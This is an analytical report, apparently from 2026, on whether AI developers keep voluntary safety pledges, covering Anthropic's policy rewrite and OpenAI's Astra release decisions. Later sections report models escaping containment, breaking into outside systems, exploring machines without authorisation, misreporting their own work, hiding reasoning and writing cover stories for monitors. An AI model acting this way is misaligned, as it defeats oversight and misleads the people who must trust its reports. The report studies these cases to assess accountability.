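METR's reviews test what a developer claims about its models, rather than whether it has kept its promises. Outsiders can sometimes look into that by comparing the promises with the company's own publications. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) did this for the 2023 commitments and found public evidence for just over half of what the companies had promised.

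### Scoring the White House commitments

By July 2024, 16 companies had signed up to the same eight commitments. Most of the commitments were worded too loosely to check with a plain yes or no. Wang and colleagues split the eight into 30 narrower indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. For instance, the commitment to protect model weights became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights.

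Two of the researchers then scored every company on every indicator, giving a 1 if the company had published enough to show that it had done what the indicator described and a 0 otherwise. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, not press reports or leaks. The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (about 76 per cent), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The researchers call this substantial agreement, but two people assigning scores by coin toss would agree about half the time. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the commitments, since careful readers can easily differ on whether a company has "empowered" its safety team.

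The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 indicators (83 per cent), followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only about five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies.

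The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, but the individual scores fit the lower figure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and the other two companies that scored above zero must have met one each, for a total of 8 out of 48 points, or about 17 per cent. The companies also did badly on their commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34 per cent, with half of them at zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

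These weak areas have little effect on the overall scores because every indicator counts equally and some commitments have more indicators than others. Public reporting has seven and the protection of model weights has three, so a company that did nothing to protect its weights would lose only 10 percentage points. Meta scored zero on protecting weights and still reached 67 per cent overall.

### What a company discloses and what it does

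A score of this kind measures what companies disclose, and they may do more or less than that. Suppose one company keeps all 30 promises but publishes evidence for 15, while another keeps only 15 and publishes evidence for all of them. Both would score 50 per cent. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so the first company could fairly object to its score.

The gap between what companies do and what they disclose is probably widest for the security of model weights, because a detailed account of a company's defences would help a thief. But at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could presumably have disclosed more without much danger.

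A score of 1 can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although it also encrypts users' messages in a way that hides child sexual exploitation from anyone looking for it. Watermarking was the highest-scoring commitment, at 92 per cent, but half the companies made no audio or images and so had nothing to mark.

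The scores also can't show whether the pledges changed anything. All 16 companies had described what their models could do, but they would have done that anyway to attract customers. The White House did not set up a way to monitor the commitments. The researchers suggest that in future, signatories should publish a report six months after signing that lists what they did for each commitment and identifies what they would not otherwise have done.

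### Grades for 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers more recent conduct. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June under 37 indicators. Five of the companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. The table gives the overall grades and the grades for published safety frameworks and "existential safety", meaning preparation for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities.

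| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The companies did worst in the area closest to forward-looking pledges. But the experts graded them against an absolute standard of good practice, so a company that promised very little and kept its word would still do badly. The institute also had to assume that official reports were truthful. It did not grade the security of model weights, the area in which Wang and colleagues found the worst record, because companies disclose so little about it.

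The index does show that one company, Z.ai, clearly broke a pledge. In Seoul in May 2024, Z.ai, then called Zhipu.ai, promised to publish a safety framework by the summit in France, which took place in February 2025. Nearly 16 months after that summit, the Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai had none. The institute also urged Mistral, another Seoul signatory, to publish a full framework. The promise to publish a framework was among the easiest of the Seoul promises to keep, since a company could meet it with a weak document. The Seoul text sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

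The institute found that four leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. The four had mostly changed their promises rather than broken them, and a scorecard based on the current text would not show those changes.

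### Anthropic's lapses of 2024

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy and listed four ways in which it had not followed the policy to the letter. Three were the evaluations that came three days late, the missing elicitation techniques and the untested sixfold margin. The fourth was that Anthropic had replaced the tasks its policy specified for testing autonomy without first updating the policy. It thought the new tasks gave a stronger test, and the old wording was ambiguous about whether the policy had to be updated too.

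Anthropic judged that none of the four lapses had created more than minimal risk, which is plausible for models of that period. It responded to the missing elicitation techniques by starting to track such gaps systematically. It responded to the other three lapses by changing the policy. For instance, after missing a three-month deadline by about three days, it extended the deadline to six months.

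Each change had a sensible reason. Anthropic concluded that its policies needed more flexibility and that it had to track its own compliance better. Outsiders could not have discovered the missing elicitation techniques on their own, so a company that had not looked, or had not told anyone, would have appeared to have a cleaner record.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's best-known lapse was releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and limitations. Google had promised the White House that it would publish such reports on significant new models. It told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. It published a short card in mid-April. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google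 of breaking its Seoul commitments, and the company replied that it was honouring them.

Google's defence depends on calling the release "experimental". But people with free accounts could use the model within days of the launch, so any danger the model card might have described was already present. If a company can decide for itself what counts as a release, it can postpone its duty to report for as long as it likes. Anthropic's 30-day rule for internal models has the same flaw. Google's delay was only three weeks, and its tests may well have been thorough, but the promise was meant to let other people judge the tests while the model was new.

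### The Roadmap's results

Anthropic's Roadmap contains the most detailed record of promises kept and changed. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists each former goal in its original wording, with its target date and result.

| Goal | Target | Result, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Completed on 29 March |
| Begin one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Completed by 2 April, with two projects |
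| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Counted as met on 8 July |
| Finish the first stage of both security projects | 30 September 2026 (originally 15 May for one) | "Broadly achieved" |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, partly done |
| Build an automated way to find holes in biological-weapons safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |

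Anthropic has not labelled any goal as missed. The two it reported as met in April 2026 were modest, since one required a non-public report on data retention and the other required only that staff choose some projects and start work. After the report, Anthropic was supposed to either set a new public goal or announce that it would not. It announced that it would not, explaining that it was already working on a major data-retention project and that internal pressure would be enough to get the work done.

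The two security projects made more progress. For one, staff built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, which would help to detect an attacker who had secretly altered the model. During this work, Anthropic began attaching digital signatures to all its internal model traffic, which has already revealed one harmless glitch. For the other, staff built test environments to see how much extreme security would slow their work, but they did little to simulate physical security, which was also part of the project.

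Anthropic came closest to missing its constitution goal. It had promised a systematic check of a sample of its training data. It ran the check, concluded that it caught nothing existing reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. It also tested its arguments about alignment by building misaligned models, but concedes that it did this less extensively than it had intended. In February, the company had expressed only moderate confidence in the parts of its alignment assessments that relied on studying a model's internal workings, and high confidence in the rest. The study of internal workings became a regular part of its assessments, and the shortfall was in the parts where it had expressed high confidence.

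Anthropic may be right that this check was useless, and a goal that turns out to be useless should be dropped. But the company set the goal, did the work, judged the result and decided what to publish about it, so readers have to take its explanation on trust. They can still use the archive to see exactly where the outcome differs from the promise, which most pledges don't allow.

### Breaking a promise and rewriting it

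If a company changes its policy before doing something the old text prohibited, it has not breached the policy in force. Checking Anthropic's conduct against its current policy on every day of 2026 might therefore have revealed no serious violation, even though the central promise of its 2023 policy was gone.

Small edits to a pledge can matter too. Until 14 May 2025, the only insiders Anthropic's level 3 security standard explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. That day, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the standard no longer had to stop any sophisticated insiders, or any insiders working for a state. It put the standard into effect eight days later. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, recalls that staff had disagreed about which insiders the standard was meant to stop, so the amendment may have cleared up real confusion, but Anthropic chose the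 version that was easier to meet.

The February 2026 rewrite was much larger. According to GovAI, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. It now specifies safeguards only one level beyond its current models, instead of two. Anthropic was previously required to have security strong enough to stop theft by states, but now only recommends it for the whole industry. The company also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of dangers and removed references to cyberattacks, without explaining why in the new policy.

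In exchange, Anthropic added the Roadmap, the Risk Reports, external review in some circumstances, and sabotage by AI as a category of risk. It kept its existing protections. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards that it could lower if competitors were careless, but now starts with weaker ones that it will raise if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead.

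### The case for the rewrite

Anthropic argues that it faced three problems at once: its thresholds had turned out to be much less clear than it expected, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company could not meet some of the requirements for the most capable models. For example, RAND wrote in its own report that its highest level of security is "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

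The first problem is clearest in biology. By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. Its results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time it was finished. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but it is hard to persuade anyone with such ambiguous evidence.

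Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year, also argues that a lone pause would achieve little. Some competitors close to the frontier would treat it as an opportunity to get ahead, and the public might see it as a false alarm because the evidence of danger would still be unclear. He adds that the old policy distorted the work, because declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have done the company great damage, which created enormous pressure to conclude that it had not. He doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable call.

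That second argument is credible because an employee defending the company had no need to reveal that its risk assessments had been under such pressure. But the same argument applies to any rule with serious consequences. A factory, for example, has a reason to report low emissions if high ones would shut it down. The usual solution is to have someone else take the measurements.

### The case against it

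Many critics felt misled. Some say that people chose careers and publicly defended Anthropic because of its promise to pause. One recalls more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees described the policy as binding. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving that impression, but says that critics have offered few specifics about who promised what to whom.

Karnofsky is right that Anthropic's promise already depended on competitors before 2026, and the critics are right that the 2023 promise was very nearly unconditional. According to GovAI, the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, allowed it to do so whenever another developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. This change,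 made in a footnote 16 months before the rewrite that caused the outcry, may have been the largest change in the promise's meaning.

The critics also argue that a promise to stop has value only if it holds when stopping is expensive. If a company can change its promise once keeping it begins to hurt the company, people who rely on the promise are relying on the company's judgement at that moment, which they could have done without the promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, concludes that the new text contains almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. Anthropic promises to make a good argument, and "they decide what is a good argument". In the version posted under the same title on the forum LessWrong, Mowshowitz does see some value in the Risk Reports, the Roadmap and the points at which executives, the board or the trust could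 veto a big advance.

The change may also affect other companies. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development gives everyone a reason to loosen their commitments further. It is harder to blame Anthropic for starting this cycle because two other companies made similar changes well before its rewrite. In February 2025, Google DeepMind made some of its safeguards depend on what others did, and that April OpenAI added its exception for careless rivals.

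GovAI first viewed the rewrite negatively, then more positively. In its view, Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it openly and add other measures. GovAI preferred the last option, partly because it had never thought a pause likely. Keeping the promise and relying on the exception would also have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot.

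However, GovAI did identify a real loss, because a pause would have required a sacrifice from Anthropic and so would have been a credible sign that the company thought the danger was serious. A Risk Report in which Anthropic admits to high risk while justifying release will not have the same effect. GovAI also thought Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on its rivals, such as minimum staffing or spending for the Roadmap's goals, and a requirement that the board approve the release of models above a certain level of capability.

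### The statement of November 2026

The dispute reached a wider public on 18 November, the day before Anthropic floated on the stock market, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers signed alongside open-source advocates and people who want AI built as fast as possible.

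More specifically, the organisers accuse Anthropic of dropping its commitments to pause, lobbying to weaken AI safety bills, and warning about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage. The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), describes this as a disconnect between the company's branding and its conduct. In *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) counted more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November. They also report that the flotation raised more than $81 billion, so the statement does not seem to have deterred many investors.

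The charge about pausing is accurate. But Anthropic announced the February rewrite and explained it at length, so "quietly" is unfair. The word better describes what happened in March 2025, when Anthropic dropped its promise to define each safety level's tests in advance. In the summary on its policy page, Anthropic called that version's updates minor and did not mention the dropped promise.

The signatures show that distrust of Anthropic extends well beyond people who have always opposed it. They are not evidence about whether it kept its pledges, since winning a Fields Medal does not qualify someone to judge whether a company followed its testing schedule. One signatory, Max Tegmark, chairs the Future of Life Institute, whose index had ranked Anthropic first in July. His signature is compatible with that ranking, because Anthropic came first with only a C+.

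Anthropic had answered a similar accusation before the flotation, when a researcher resigned and said the company was "gambling with our lives". According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the company replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. It also cited its Responsible Scaling Policy, which City AM describes as setting out when to slow development. That description fits the policy before February 2026 much better than the present one.

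### What can a revisable promise do?

A company will keep a promise it is free to revise as long as keeping it costs less than revising it, counting the money it would lose through embarrassment, resignations and lost customers. Suppose revising a promise would cost a hypothetical company $500 million. The company would keep a promise to build a $100 million filter, but it would revise a promise to pause for a year if the pause cost $20 billion.

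Anthropic's history fits this pattern. Karnofsky credits the old policy with making the company's filters against biological and chemical misuse much harder to get around. Building them took work from many departments with other priorities, and the public goal made it difficult for any of them to refuse. Staff who wanted to relax one safeguard were reminded that the company would have to explain the change in its next public report. But the old policy's requirements for the most capable models might have meant pausing for years, and Anthropic removed them before they applied.

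So Karnofsky and the critics may both be right, but about different promises. A promise that a company can revise can get it to adopt moderately expensive safeguards, and it leaves a record that lets outsiders see what has changed. But it can't be relied on to produce the most expensive steps, which the worst dangers would require.

In November, less than nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic declared that it had met its automated-research threshold. GovAI notes that this threshold uses the same measure of progress as Anthropic's previous highest research threshold, and Karnofsky says that crossing the earlier one would have required a pause or a slowdown. A critic can say that Anthropic dropped the promise just before it would have mattered, while Karnofsky can reply that Anthropic could declare this honestly because it no longer had to stop as a result. Nobody can know whether the company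 would have said the same thing under the old rule. Even if it had, it might have escaped the obligation, either because the declaration concerned future models or because a competitor's behaviour had triggered the exception.

### How to make revision costly

Having competitors stop at the same time would make a pause more likely by reducing *K*, since a company loses less ground if nobody overtakes it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development by mid-2026, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. But each endorsement depends on several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on identical and verifiable terms. None specifies what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide, so for now an endorsement commits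 a company to almost nothing.

The alternative is to raise *R*. A developer could promise that any weakening of its policy will take effect only after a notice period, while improvements apply at once. With six months' notice, Anthropic's old promise would have expired in August 2026, before the November declaration, but with twelve months' notice it would still have been in force. At present Anthropic only has to publish a new text by the day it takes effect, and California allows developers 30 days after a material change to publish theirs. A twelve-month notice period would also make a company keep its mistakes for a year, including rules that made its testing worse, and it would do little good if the company could abolish it without notice.

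Requiring somebody else's agreement would solve that problem. Anthropic's board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before it amends the policy, but the trust cannot block the change. If it could, Anthropic would have to persuade people outside its management that the change was wise. The trustees might well have accepted Karnofsky's argument. A veto would be most useful against a hurried change made while a finished model is waiting for release.

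Anthropic's public share offering adds a weaker form of pressure. US securities law forbids companies to mislead investors on important matters, so a company that sold shares partly on its safety record would take a legal risk if it secretly ignored its own safety policy. But the law would not stop it from openly weakening the policy.

A statute could hold developers to their original pledges, though existing ones mostly do not. California's SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own framework but lets the developer rewrite the framework at any time if it publishes and justifies the change. Because the law deters breaking a commitment much more than rewriting one, a company that expects to miss a commitment now has an extra reason to delete it first.

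Only a minimum standard written by someone other than the developer would remove that incentive. Legislators can give way under pressure too, as New York's did when they agreed to remove the ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk, but they have to do it in public. A law would also apply to competitors, which answers Anthropic's main objection to pausing alone. GovAI argues that if competition really does prevent any developer from being careful alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder than it has for rules that bind all developers.

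## Does risk research change what gets released?

A company can run every test it promised without the results changing any decision. To show that risk research affected a release, an outsider would have to know what the company would have done without it, which nobody can observe directly.

Outsiders get a lopsided view of release decisions because companies announce delays, which make them look careful, but rarely publish the discussion behind a decision, the options they rejected or the warnings they did not act on. Delays can also have many causes other than caution. The company may be short of computing power, the model may be too slow or too expensive to run, or a rival's launch may make it sensible to wait. Governments can intervene too, as the United States did in June 2026 when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. A company whose product isn't good enough yet has an obvious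 reason to say it is being cautious.

### How much does a delay prove?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a way to think about this. In an invented example, an outsider starts with a belief of 0.5 that a company's risk research affects its releases. The company then delays a launch. If research matters at the company, the chance of such a delay was 0.6. If it doesn't, the chance was still 0.3, because of all the other reasons for delay. The outsider's new belief is

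(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.30 / 0.45 ≈ 0.67

That is a modest gain, since the delay was only twice as likely if research matters.

Now suppose the company had published a criterion in January. It would test its next model on 1 June, and if the model solved more than 60 per cent of a named set of hacking exercises, it would postpone the launch until outsiders had tested a new filter. On 1 June the model solves 70 per cent, and the company postpones. Late chips could still have caused a delay, but rarely this delay at this moment, so the chance of seeing it if research doesn't matter falls to 0.05. The outsider's belief rises to 0.30 / 0.325, or about 0.92, because far fewer other explanations fit, though the research may be no better than before.

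Outsiders can also use the criterion to spot a company that ignores its own results. If the model solves 70 per cent and the company launches on schedule, the outsider's belief falls to (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.95), or about 0.30. But the criterion would be much less useful without the date. A company that could test whenever it liked could wait until a launch was running late, then test and present the delay as caution. If that possibility raises the 0.05 to 0.2, the outsider's belief after a delay rises only to 0.75.

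None of this corrects for decisions that outsiders never hear about. A company might receive serious warnings about ten launches in a year, delay two and go ahead with the other eight. If it announces only the delays, its public record will include only the warnings it heeded.

Risk research can lead a developer to stop a release, postpone it, limit who may use the model, or change the safeguards around it. Readers can assess the research's influence on each of the real decisions below by asking whether the developer had published a criterion beforehand, what evidence it found, what it did, and what else might explain its choice.

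### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its level 3 protections, which no earlier model had received. Anthropic's already public policy required these stronger protections for any model that had reached the relevant threshold or that the company had not yet shown to be far enough below it.

Anthropic said it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed AI Safety Level 3 protections. When it launched the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it had decided that the protections were unnecessary but warned that models in the near future might need them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company then began to put them in place in anticipation of those models. This is a clear case of a developer acting on a forecast, although the forecast had no date or probability.

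The protections included classifiers that checked prompts and answers in real time and blocked a narrow class of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company also used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights, including limits on how fast data could leave its secure systems. Such limits work because the weights are so large. If the weights took up 1,000 gigabytes and a thief could move only 10 gigabytes a day without setting off an alarm, the theft would take 100 days.

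Concern for reputation and business customers' preference for good security could explain some of this. But neither gives a company much reason to build filters that use extra computation and sometimes refuse legitimate questions about biology. Anthropic probably would not have built these filters, or not as soon, without research into biological risks and a policy that referred to it.

The case provides much less evidence about release dates. The protections were ready on launch day, so we don't know whether Anthropic would have held Opus 4 back without them. Two months earlier, the company had also dropped its promise to define its level 4 tests before building a level 3 model. Keeping that promise might have caused a delay. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post that criticises the company for changing the commitment, one reader asks whether Anthropic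 technically avoided breaking it by calling the level 3 measures provisional. That may be so, but a company that relies on this distinction gets credit for caution without admitting that it has reached the level at which the promise applied.

### Astra and the August pause

OpenAI's decisions in the summer of 2026 are harder to interpret, because an incident and a worrying test result came within weeks of each other. OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a security test, and OpenAI did not find out until a week later, according to Fortune (2026). After testing Astra, a model that had no part in the break-in, OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported.

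OpenAI had published a criterion for the test result but not for the incident. Its framework already required safeguards during the development of any Critical model, but did not cover how OpenAI would respond if a model attacked another company. The published rule might also change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework.

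OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to the break-in. The company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. After 7 August, it began monitoring all of Astra's work with tools, rather than only training and evaluation, and applied its strictest security rules to that work. Many Astra jobs remained on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work.

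Only some of these steps can be traced to risk research. The two-week pause followed the break-in, and a company with no safety research might also have paused after discovering that its models had attacked somebody. The extra monitoring and security for Astra, however, followed the test result, and both took more resources than a company would need just to look careful. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computation as the work it monitored.

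The evidence about Astra grew stronger over the following weeks. OpenAI tested the model on a public benchmark of known software flaws, and it scored 100 per cent. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the user opened a web page. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

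OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, before it published that conclusion. By 3 September it was releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations, with paying customers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). This was less than four weeks after the first public warning. A spokesperson told Fortune that the launch was some weeks late, partly because everything had stopped after the break-in and partly because the company then took extra time over safety. Outsiders can't tell how much of the delay was due to each.

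The research had a more visible effect on the terms of the release. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It also trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test used the hardest hacking exercises and gave models a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed that test after the Hugging Face break-in, so its safety team did use the incident to examine the next model.

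There were commercial and political reasons for caution too. OpenAI faced a lawsuit over the break-in and had limited an earlier release at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies as trying to reassure governments about danger and investors about growth before going public. But an upcoming share sale is a poor predictor of caution. In the same week, Anthropic released updated models that addressed complaints about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals.

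OpenAI and Anthropic drew different conclusions from similar events. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems during tests, yet in August the company argued that its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both companies were slowing some releases but neither was stopping. Sam Altman acknowledged at the time that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". The companies' public statements don't establish whether OpenAI had more worrying evidence about its models or the two companies required different amounts of evidence before they would pause.

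### Eleven days in September

The new controls failed within about a month. On 20 September, an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the mechanism meant to stop the model also failed. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

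In August, OpenAI had already said that staff were expected to pause an activity if the company's monitors raised their highest alert and they could not show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI went well beyond that promise when it stopped all of its most advanced training, because the rule covered only a single piece of work.

The commercial explanations are weaker here than in August, because the pause stopped work on every future product at once. But ordinary prudence explains the pause quite well. OpenAI had just learned that its environment leaked and its emergency stop didn't work, and any competent engineering company would have shut the system down to repair it. If the chance of a pause after such an escape was 0.6 at a company where risk research matters and 0.55 at one where it doesn't, seeing the pause would raise the outsider's belief that risk research matters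 at OpenAI from 0.5 to only 0.52.

The repairs are more informative than the pause. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now has no live access to the internet, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company also had its strongest models attack the new containment. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways for supposedly isolated tasks to communicate. Anticipatory research is meant to find such holes before a model uses them on its own initiative. An outsider judging how much this research affected training would want to know which holes staff closed before training restarted on 1 October and which they found only afterwards.

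### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September, during that pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had planned to launch the model in October and that it was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

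OpenAI shelved a new model that Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said was worse than its predecessor in two respects. She said it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

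OpenAI had not published the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet. Its capability thresholds cover dangerous abilities, which don't include dishonesty or overstepping instructions. In August, OpenAI had said it would require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour, but it didn't say what result would be good enough. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short, or whether OpenAI would have released a slightly better model.

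There are also good commercial reasons to shelve a model like this. Customers don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. OpenAI already had a strong product on sale in GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old, and it expected its next models to be even more capable. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers lost only weeks of access to an improved model.

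Even so, this is the best evidence among these cases that research changed what a company released. OpenAI gave up a more capable product shortly before launch, after internal tests and without any known incident involving the model. Suppose a developer that cared only about sales would have shelved the model with probability 0.2, and one that took safety research seriously would have done so with probability 0.6. An outsider who thought OpenAI equally likely to be either kind would then raise the probability that it took safety research seriously from 0.5 to 0.75. If OpenAI had published a pass mark, that probability could have risen much further, and readers could have checked whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the same standard.

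An unreleased model isn't always a sign of caution. Anthropic said in August that it had no plans to release its Model 2. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to sell, and that Model 2 was one of them. Anthropic's staff were using the model heavily.

### Forecasts, tests and incidents

Forward-looking pledges are supposed to make companies act before anything goes wrong. An action prompted by a forecast or a test is therefore much better evidence that the pledges work than one prompted by an incident, since almost any company would respond to an incident even without a pledge.

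| Decision | What prompted it | Public criterion beforehand? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's level 3 safeguards, May 2025 | A forecast, then tests that could not rule out danger | Yes | Safeguards, with no known delay |
| OpenAI's halt to internal use of a long-running model, July 2026 | Misbehaviour while staff were using it | No | Monitoring, before staff could use it again |
| OpenAI's two-week training pause, August 2026 | The Hugging Face break-in | No | Isolation and monitoring of training |
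| Astra's extra controls and limited release, August–September 2026 | Tests | Yes, in a framework that OpenAI was rewriting | Security, access and probably the date |
| OpenAI's pause of training and evaluation, September 2026 | A model's escape to the internet | Only for a single piece of work | Training environment |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Tests | No pass mark | Whether the model came out |
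| Anthropic's six-week pause of new releases, November 2026 | Concerns about security | No | Release dates |

Only the 2025 decision began with a forecast, while the others began with tests, incidents or general concern. Tests usually give only weeks of warning, as with Astra, and by then the company has already built the model and wants to sell it. A forecasting programme that guided decisions should have produced more evidence of its influence, such as a company delaying a training run because it expected the model to be too capable for its security measures.

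A forecasting programme that guided decisions should have left more evidence than this, such as a company delaying a training run because it expected the model to be too capable for its security measures to protect.

The July case shows why testing can't always replace learning from incidents. OpenAI had tested the model before letting staff use it, but the tests missed problems that appeared in long-running work. OpenAI then built a new monitoring system and replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitors caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one example, the model found that a resource had disappeared and began exploring other machines without a good reason, including some that belonged to other employees. OpenAI could hardly have designed that replay before the model misbehaved,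 so some learning from incidents is unavoidable. It matters whether those incidents happen inside the company or, as with Hugging Face, to somebody else.

Anthropic's November pause is the hardest to classify. It followed months of public argument about the company's conduct and came 11 days after the company went public, when a pause could no longer spoil the share sale. It also came six days after a report that many of its staff were frightened of its unreleased models. If staff pressure caused the pause, research may still have contributed, because the staff had presumably formed their opinions by studying the models.

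### Warnings that did not stop anything

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published in Axios on 24 November, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had become difficult or impossible to contain or control. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

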